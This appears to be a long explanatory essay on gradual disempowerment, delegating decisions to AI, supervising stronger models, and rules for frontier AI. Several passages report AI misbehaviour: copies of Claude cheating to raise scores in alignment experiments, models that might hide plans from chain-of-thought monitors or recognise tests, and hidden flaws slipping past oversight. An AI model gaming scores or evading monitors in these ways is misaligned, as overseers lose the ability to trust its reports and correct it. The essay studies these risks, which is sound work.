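*Delegation* means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. For example, a company may let a program answer its customers, or a hospital may let one read its scans. Premises 4 and 5 suggest a conflict in which machines take control from people who want to keep it. But people could also lose control without such a conflict, by delegating one thing after another, each time for a good reason.

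### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts gradual delegation to AI with the abrupt takeovers that researchers usually discuss. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work and cooperation, which keeps them roughly in line with human interests even where nobody planned it. As AI replaces people, both that need and the explicit controls weaken.

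Companies have to pay people to get work done. Those people spend their wages on food, housing and holidays, so other companies can profit by supplying these things. If AI systems could do the same work for less, a company that kept its staff out of loyalty would have higher costs than its rivals and might go out of business. Once most companies had switched to AI, people would have less to spend, and more of the economy would supply whatever the remaining buyers wanted, perhaps mainly chips and electricity.

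Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Armed police and soldiers were waiting, but they held back, and the country's leader resigned nine days later. A government with an army of obedient machines would not have to worry that its forces might refuse to shoot protesters.

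Dean Ball similarly argues in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that political power has always depended on the cooperation of many people, but might no longer do so if machines did the policing and data centres provided the revenue. People could then lose their influence even if they still voted regularly. Ball leads a policy team at OpenAI but was giving a personal view.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments with rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to give them a say. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions may survive if they exist before the money arrives. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy elsewhere.

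Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out, because those people end up with less influence than their neighbours. If AI systems produced most news, entertainment and arguments, harmful beliefs could keep spreading without healthy, productive people to pass them on.

Changes in one area make changes in others harder to resist. A government might try to protect jobs by law, for example, but companies that profit from automation could use some of those profits to lobby and advertise against the law.

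The process could begin while people still do much of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, points out that workers will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone. A more efficient team may win even if its work reflects its human members' values less well than work they would have done alone.

Delegating work and decisions to AI systems could leave people unable to decide their own fate, even if no system wants power or tries to dominate anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people are numerous, prosperous and formally in charge but have no real influence. It counts this loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it.

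David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin in an interview that he put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. He argued that people could lose control even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals.

### The decline of the British aristocracy

One objection is that groups have lost power before without suffering much. In the mid-19th century, a few thousand families owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land, and landowners dominated Parliament. In 1880, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons came from the nobility or gentry, according to The New York Review of Books. Land values then collapsed, while financiers and industrialists grew richer. Between the world wars, barely a tenth of the House's members came from the landowning class.

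Many aristocrats nevertheless remained comfortable, and most other people became much better off. Humans might similarly have a smaller share of power in a far richer world. Some people who make this argument add that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, as people outside the aristocracy did.

The main reply is that industry still needed people, and aristocrats were people. They could invest in railways, join company boards or marry into industrial families. They also needed the same food, clean air and property laws as the people who replaced them in Parliament. AI systems don't need food or clean air, and people might have nothing to offer an economy where machines did every job better and more cheaply.

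Britain is also an unusually mild example. Revolutionaries in France and Russia took the property of many aristocrats and killed some of them. Even in Britain, kings at first fought to keep their powers, and Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649. The British case shows that a group can lose its dominance and still live well, but courts and police run by other humans protected the aristocrats. Whether people would have similar protection depends on who controls the courts and police once AI does most of their work.

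### Who would own the machines

People can have economic power without earning wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long critique of the paper, points out that people would still own companies, land and shares. If AI did all the work and received no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them and give people the money.

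The following example shows what would have to change for people to lose out. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and AI systems own 1%, and that people's wealth grows by 5% a year while the systems' wealth grows by 10%. The systems will own as much as people after t years, where

99 × 1.05^t = 1.10^t.

This gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 years. By then, people will be about 125 times as rich as at the start, but they will own only half of everything, and their share will still be falling. People could therefore become much richer while losing economic influence.

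But the calculation assumes that AI systems can own wealth and that people cannot get the same returns. AI systems currently can't legally own anything, and if they invested faithfully on people's behalf, people's wealth would grow just as fast. The critique therefore predicts that wealth and power will become concentrated among a small number of people, and estimates that this is about ten times as likely as everyone being disempowered despite successful alignment. It argues that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies are unlikely to compete so fiercely that they all lose control, because they could ask honest AI advisers to warn them.

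Someone with no savings, no job and no vote that mattered would still have lost control of their future, whether to a machine or to its owner. The critique also describes how even the owners could lose out. Hundreds of companies might compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users, and people might come to prefer the systems that did not warn them about the consequences.

Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the scenarios show society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, with feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from a historian of warfare, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People who expect to lose their jobs or their vote might organise long before that happens, and the conflict could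 change the course of events.

Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely. Resistance is easiest while companies and governments still need workers, because a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the strikers' work. A gradual loss of control would give people time to respond, but the longer they waited, the less bargaining power they would have.

### Workers' share of income

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching the labour share, the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026) reports that the US share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. By a broader measure, which uses gross domestic income as the total, workers received only 49.6% between July and September, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they got less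 than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The two figures are shares of different totals, so they do not show a fall of three percentage points in three months.

Most of the decline in workers' share of income happened before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share for businesses outside farming at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr says the fall began in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that recent productivity gains came largely from a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Other economists blame workers' weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record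 their income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

The labour share is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to disempower people. It also measures only how income is split between workers and owners, and the owners are human. A fall caused by AI would fit the critique's prediction of concentrated wealth at least as well as the paper's prediction that everyone loses control. A much faster fall while companies were replacing many workers with AI would be stronger evidence.

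### Supervising experts

People have always depended on others who know more than they do. A car owner who hears a strange noise may have no idea whether the mechanic's expensive diagnosis is correct. Economists call this the *principal-agent problem*. One party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to act on their behalf, but the agent has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. ("Agent" here means someone who acts for another, whether or not they make plans of their own.)

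Societies have found many partial solutions. The table compares how some of them work with human experts and with AI systems.

| Safeguard | With a human expert | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Another doctor may have trained elsewhere | Copies of a model share its mistakes |
| Penalties | A surgeon can lose money or a licence | A person or company has to bear the penalty |
| Payment by results | A builder gets paid after an inspection | Training can reward only what developers can measure |
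| Track record | A lawyer may have decades of past cases | Companies often replace a model within months |
| Close monitoring | Staff resent it and it costs a lot | Developers can record and replay everything |

The one clear advantage of AI systems over human employees is that they are easier to monitor. A developer can put the same model through a thousand slightly different temptations to steal, with the model remembering none of the previous ones, which no employer could do with an accountant. The weakness of these tests is that a capable model may recognise them.

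Payment by results can also backfire. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measurable parts draw effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may stop teaching anything that isn't on the test. AI training has the same problem. OpenAI, for example, unintentionally rewarded the cheating that contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

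The principal-agent problem gets worse as the gap in knowledge grows. Patients cannot perform surgery, but they can tell whether they can walk afterwards, and other surgeons can review the operation. If an AI system understood medicine far better than any surgeon, people could still count how many patients recovered, but they would have much more trouble judging a decision whose results took 30 years to appear.

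### Work that is easy to check

People don't have to be able to do a task to check it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051. The difference in difficulty is far larger for numbers hundreds of digits long. A computer can multiply two of them instantly, but there may be nobody who knows how to factor the product.

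A machine-checked proof is a clear example of work that is hard to do but easy to check. The author writes every step in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. The program doesn't need the skill it took to find the proof, and the check works the same way whether the author was a person or an AI, whatever their motives. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean, because the program would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

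Software falls in the middle. Tests can show that a program gives the right answers in the cases someone thought to try, but a hidden flaw might appear only when a user types something unusual. Research strategy is even harder to check, because a poor choice of question can produce years of competent but useless work. Even experts often disagree about research strategy, which is one reason the TASTE test had to use researchers' preferences as its answers.

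The quality of the checking can matter as much as the quality of the work. Suppose an AI system does a fraction s of its tasks well, and that the checker accepts all the good work but also a fraction m of the bad work. The share of accepted work that is bad is then

(1 − s)m / (s + (1 − s)m).

| Good work (s) | Bad work the checker misses (m) | Bad share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 1.5% |
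| 40% | 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.5% |

A system that fails more than half the time can be quite safe to use if the checker is very good, but with a poor checker, safety depends almost entirely on the system. The formula also assumes that the kinds of good and bad work the system produces stay the same, but a system trying to deceive the checker would choose the kinds of bad work that the checker misses. Its overall error rate could remain low while the few errors that got through were the most harmful ones.

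Delegation is safest when people can easily check the result, undo it if it is wrong, and limit the harm from a single mistake. These conditions hold when an AI system suggests repairs to a test version of a website, but none of them holds when it chooses which diseases a country will study for the next 20 years.

### Weaker supervisors and stronger models

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried to study this problem before superhuman systems existed. They used a small, weak model in place of the human supervisor and a much stronger model in place of the future system. They trained the strong model on the weak model's answers, many of which were wrong, to find out whether it would copy the mistakes or use its existing capabilities to outperform the weak model.

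They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the training closed. If the weak model scored 60%, the strong model scored 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the training closed half the gap:

(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

On standard language tasks, a model from the GPT-4 family typically closed about half the performance gap after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Encouraging the stronger model to stick to its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. This task is much closer to the kind of judgement people find hard to supervise.

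Burns and colleagues explained that a future model might copy human errors more readily, because it would be very good at predicting what people say. Their strong model's original training data also included many human examples of the tasks, but none would exist for tasks beyond human ability. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024.

Later research tried to strengthen the supervisor. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story the judge had not read. Human judges picked the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Debate helped because the models could quote passages from the story that proved the other wrong, but a dispute over research strategy might have no such passages.

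*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) measured how often supervision succeeds as the gap in ability grows. The researchers rated models on four games between a supervisor and a stronger opponent. When the opponent was rated 400 points higher, a lead that gives an expected score of 0.91 in chess, the supervisor succeeded in about 52% of debates but found a deliberately hidden flaw in computer code only about 10% of the time.

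By 2026, AI systems were doing this research themselves. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. Working with small open models, the copies closed 97% of the gap, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. However, the best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized Claude model. Some of the copies also tried to raise their scores by cheating, for example by ignoring the weak teacher and choosing the most common answer. Anthropic could catch this because it knew the correct answers, but it wouldn't know them for a task that no person could do or check.

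### Reading a model's reasoning

If people can't judge a decision by its result, they can try to find out how the system reached it. Many current models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A person or another model can read it for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

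*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from many of the leading laboratories, called monitoring a model's written reasoning promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour goes unnoticed. The reasoning can reveal a bad plan because developers who reward a model only for its final answer give it no direct reason to hide one. If they penalise bad plans in the reasoning, the model may learn to carry them out without writing them down. OpenAI therefore tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. It also hid that reasoning from users in its first reasoning product, partly to avoid pressure to make it look acceptable.

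Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on this method less and less.

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at controlling it.
3. Models can solve much harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

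Pachocki thinks researchers may overcome these problems, for example by training monitors that also have access to the numbers inside the network. Even so, he expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

This is a particular problem for delegation, because reading a model's reasoning matters most for work that people can't check in other ways. Such work is likely to become more common as models improve. Reading the reasoning matters much less for a machine-checked proof, where a person can safely ignore how the model found the answer.

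### Competence and authority

Even if people could verify that an AI system made better decisions than they did, it would not follow that they should obey it. Competence, the ability to do something well, does not by itself give anyone authority, the right to make decisions that others have a duty to follow. A ship's crew take orders from the captain even if a passenger knows more about engines.

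The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how competence can justify authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that authority should help people act on the reasons they already have. Normally, one person has authority over another if the second will probably act on those reasons better by following the first person's instructions than by deciding alone.

Suppose a hiker who wants to get home alive has hired an experienced mountain guide. The guide says to turn back, although the sky looks clear to the hiker. If the hiker obeyed only when he already agreed, the guide's knowledge would be useless in the cases where it mattered. Raz therefore thinks a legitimate instruction should replace the hiker's own judgement of the weather, not just be one more thing to consider.

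Such authority is limited. The guide has no say over whether the hiker should get married, and a hiker who knew the mountain better would have less reason to obey. In later work, Raz added that authority is justified only on matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Someone might end up with a better spouse by following a computer's instructions, but most people would rather choose for themselves.

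In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about what a government should do, but argues that being right does not make anyone the boss. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. A good financial adviser might make most clients richer, for example, but has no right to command them, so a client who ignores the advice is being foolish but not disobedient.

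Estlund argues mainly against rule by experts. He holds that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. He thinks democratic procedures can meet this requirement if they also tend to produce better decisions than chance would. They need not make better decisions than the wisest possible ruler.

Raz's account gives more support to delegating to AI than Estlund's, but its test is demanding. A system would have to serve the reasons that apply to the people it instructs, not just its developer's goals, and those people would need good evidence that it did. Nobody can tell whether a system passes this test if its decisions can't be checked. For Estlund, even perfect evidence of the system's competence would not show that anyone had given it the right to rule.

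### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, an Axios report made this an open dispute between the leading AI companies. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely give such systems authority instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic responded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

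Supporters of handing decisions to AI systems argue that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all. Around 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars had 80% fewer fatal crashes, replacing every human driver would save about 32,000 lives a year, and people who insisted on driving would be risking others' lives as well as their own. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that was better than doctors at choosing treatments or better than officials at preventing disasters. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can be selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

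Raz's account supports much of this. Passengers already have strong reasons to avoid killing anyone, and they would act on those reasons better by letting the car drive. Most people also care more about arriving safely than about steering. But decisions about how to run an economy lack three advantages that self-driving cars have. Crashes are easy to count, a city can test the cars on a few streets, and it can withdraw them if the results are bad.

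The car's competence doesn't give it authority, either. Passengers choose where to go, and a good safety record wouldn't entitle the manufacturer to forbid anyone to drive. A legislature could pass such a ban, and on Estlund's view people who disagreed might still have a duty to obey it, but that duty would come from the legislature's authority.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over the future in return for a cure for cancer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Neither named Anthropic.

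The best argument for their position holds even if AI makes good decisions. People may reasonably want a say in how they live even if someone else would choose better, just as citizens of a well-run colony may want independence. Handing over control may also be impossible to undo. Human governments make many mistakes, but voters can remove a government they regret electing. If people gave an AI system control of the economy and the police and later decided they had misjudged it, they could take control back only if the system let them.

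Amodei denied holding the view critics attributed to him. In a long post the same day, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should not sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei also compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which might be faster than democracy but still not justified. Axios stood by its report.

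Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", almost the same words Altman had used about a gradual handover earlier in the month. Amodei's view of letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish was "mixed". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he thought more independence for AI was often desirable in such cases and would save many lives. But he also thought that companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, and that limits might be needed on AI developing its successors on its own.

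This is close to the distinction between competence and authority, and it is a reply to the charge that anyone who trusts AI with a difficult task must want AI to rule. It also fits Amodei's remark, quoted in the original Axios report, that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which Estlund could accept.

Some of his other remarks are harder to classify. According to The Straits Times, he said in February 2026 that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", which could mean a surgical robot or a system that decides which patients receive treatment. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, perhaps guided by human values. That would be governing by almost any definition, but his describing it doesn't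 mean he recommends it.

He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. The accusation is partly fair, since OpenAI and Meta also sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. It can also be made against Anthropic, which told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Amodei has not said how much of the company's next models Claude should be allowed to build alone.

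Many decisions are both political and technical. Setting a country's interest rate is a technical problem, but it also affects who can afford a house. Most democracies have given this decision to central banks, whose officials know far more about it than voters do. Elected governments usually choose those officials and set their goals, and they can change the law if the officials fail. An AI system might do the same job under the same conditions, as long as enough people still understood monetary policy to notice when the system was failing.

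Amodei's rule would clearly forbid a parliament from giving its votes to an AI model. It is less clear how the rule applies if every member asks the same model how to vote and nearly always follows its advice. Although each member would have delegated only the analysis of bills, together they would have let the model decide what became law. Members could reduce this risk by consulting several independently built models and by analysing some bills without AI, so that they could still recognise bad advice.

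## Rules for AI systems with superhuman abilities

Whoever has final authority over AI systems will need rules about which ones companies may build and release. Companies and governments have tried or proposed four main kinds: safeguards that apply once a model reaches a stated level of ability, laws for the largest developers, limits on development, and better defences in the rest of society. These depend on different premises of the argument, so people who disagree about the premises tend to disagree about the rules.

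### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability in one domain at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Several leading developers have published frameworks that set these thresholds in advance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks list abilities that would create intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. They also describe when the developer will test for those abilities and how the results will affect its decisions.

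The table summarises the thresholds in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make known threats | Helps experts make dangerous new ones, or does all the work itself |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems |
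| AI research | Helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Makes progress in four weeks that took about five times as long in 2024 |

A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level needs them even during development, when someone could steal it or it could cause harm inside the company.

Thresholds like these fit the weaker version of premise 3, in which AI systems surpass people in only some abilities. Setting them also requires a judgement about premise 4, because a developer has to decide which abilities bring dangerous power. The thresholds don't depend on premise 5, since even a perfectly obedient model could help its user make a weapon.

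Rules that set a separate threshold for each ability could miss a system that is dangerous because of a combination of abilities, none of which reaches its own threshold. A model that was fairly good at hacking, persuading people and earning money might worry Bostrom more than one that was brilliant only at chemistry. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold for such combinations, and it no longer covers persuasion, as an earlier version did.

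Testing is also slow. The Frontier Model Forum describes a kind of test in which beginners attempt the main steps of a simulated attack with and without a model, and researchers measure how much the model helps. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with a similar design, but by the time its results appeared in February 2026, developers had released better models than the ones it tested.

Developers may also use a model themselves long before they release it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased model called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A rule that applied only at release would not cover Model 2, even if it were already helping to build its successor.

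Developers generally set these thresholds and judge their own models against them. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, thezvi agreed in *Claude Opus 4.6* with the safety level the company had chosen for the model, but argued that the company's process was breaking down and might well give the wrong answer for Opus 5.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix such flaws before similar models became common.

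The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such an account for a model it was not selling.

Anthropic's 2025 safety policy had listed hacking as an ability to investigate but set no formal threshold for it, so the company seems to have based the restriction largely on its own judgement rather than on a rule written in advance. This allowed Anthropic to respond to an ability its policy had not fully anticipated, but it left outsiders with no stated standard for checking the decision.

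Some people suspected marketing. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which users recalled that OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, a far weaker model, because of safety concerns. Epoch AI's mixed findings about the newer model's hacking ability support a middle position.

Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the general public but eventually wanted users to have safe access to models of the same class. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it publicly released one such model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

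Anthropic later turned this into a two-tier system. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the public version, refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or hands them to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic relaxes those safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for defenders and researchers it has vetted.

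This system lets developers treat a model's abilities separately. A student can use the model for mathematics without getting its best help with hacking, although the student has to trust that the safeguards will correctly identify dangerous requests. The system protects only against people who use the model through Anthropic. It would not stop a thief with a copy of the model, or a rival that released an equally capable one without restrictions.

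Nine weeks may be long enough for Apple or Google to repair many flaws in their own products, but it is probably too short for a hospital with old equipment, a small budget and no security team.

### State and European laws

Restrictions like Project Glasswing are voluntary, but a growing number of laws require developers to plan for serious risks.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
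| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025 | Test the most capable general models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |

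According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law applies to companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

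SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty and lets the public compare companies. But the law doesn't set a limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company with weak thresholds could comply and still release a dangerous model. Independent audits would help most with companies that have good frameworks but don't follow them.

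California's law addresses both misuse and loss of control. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, if a model contributed in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user. Legislators therefore only had to consider premise 5 plausible enough to make developers prepare, without deciding whether it was true.

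The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with what it calls systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for violations since August 2026.

A separate part of the Act covers AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. It requires human oversight even of systems with ordinary abilities, so it is more about delegating tasks to AI than about human dominance. A July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

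### Computing power as a trigger

Some AI laws use the amount of computation in a model's training to determine which rules apply to it. SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model with 200 billion adjustable numbers and 15 trillion tokens would need

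6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

The model would be over the European line but well under the Californian one.

Computing power is a convenient trigger because a company can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. It is also expensive, so small companies and university researchers seldom reach the threshold. But it works as a measure of danger only if the most capable models also take the most computing power to train.

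In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish warned that a rule triggered only by 10^26 operations could miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

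Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26. If so, California's trigger would cover the models that matter most today, though perhaps not their equivalents in a year or two.

As algorithms improve, developers can produce the same ability with less computation, so a system with that ability may fall below a computation threshold that would once have covered it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25.

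Anthropic supported the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June it has urged legislators to use 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most rivals', because it thinks it trains models more efficiently. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 1.3 years of progress (log 10 / log 6).

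A lower threshold also covers more models that are no longer remarkable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can thus include inefficient models with ordinary abilities while missing efficient, dangerous ones.

Pachocki and Kaplan appear to disagree about what drives AI progress. Pachocki writes that over several years, progress comes from more computing power, and that the companies with the most computing power tend to make the important algorithmic discoveries. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have mattered more in recent years but still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both could be right if companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than for a single training run. A regulator might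 therefore learn more from a company's total computing power than from the amount it used to train one model.

McCandlish similarly wants rules to take account of what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. The EU AI Act already allows the Commission to designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its abilities justify it. Regulators can probably best use computing power to decide which companies to look at first, and capability tests to decide what to require of them.

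### Slowdowns and bans

Thresholds and laws of this kind allow development to continue as long as developers take precautions. Pachocki thinks this is no longer enough. In September 2026 he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants governments to turn voluntary frameworks into mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He hopes companies will often slow down voluntarily until those standards exist.

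OpenAI published the essay three days after it released GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) points out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day, OpenAI announced that its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for each day of human work. Pachocki admits that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. According to Fortune, OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

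In November Pachocki proposed a way for companies to slow down together. They would adopt common limits based partly on a measurement called pretraining loss, and each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often convert average loss to perplexity, which would be 4 here, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better predictions.

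Unlike the number of operations, loss reflects some improvements in algorithms. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but thinks limits based on loss have drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much better at hacking.

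The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

The statement concerns the strong version of premise 3. Its supporters have to think premises 4 and 5 likely enough to justify giving up or delaying the benefits, but they don't have to be certain of them. The statement would not stop a company from building a system that was superhuman only at hacking and AI research, even though such a system might help build a superintelligence.

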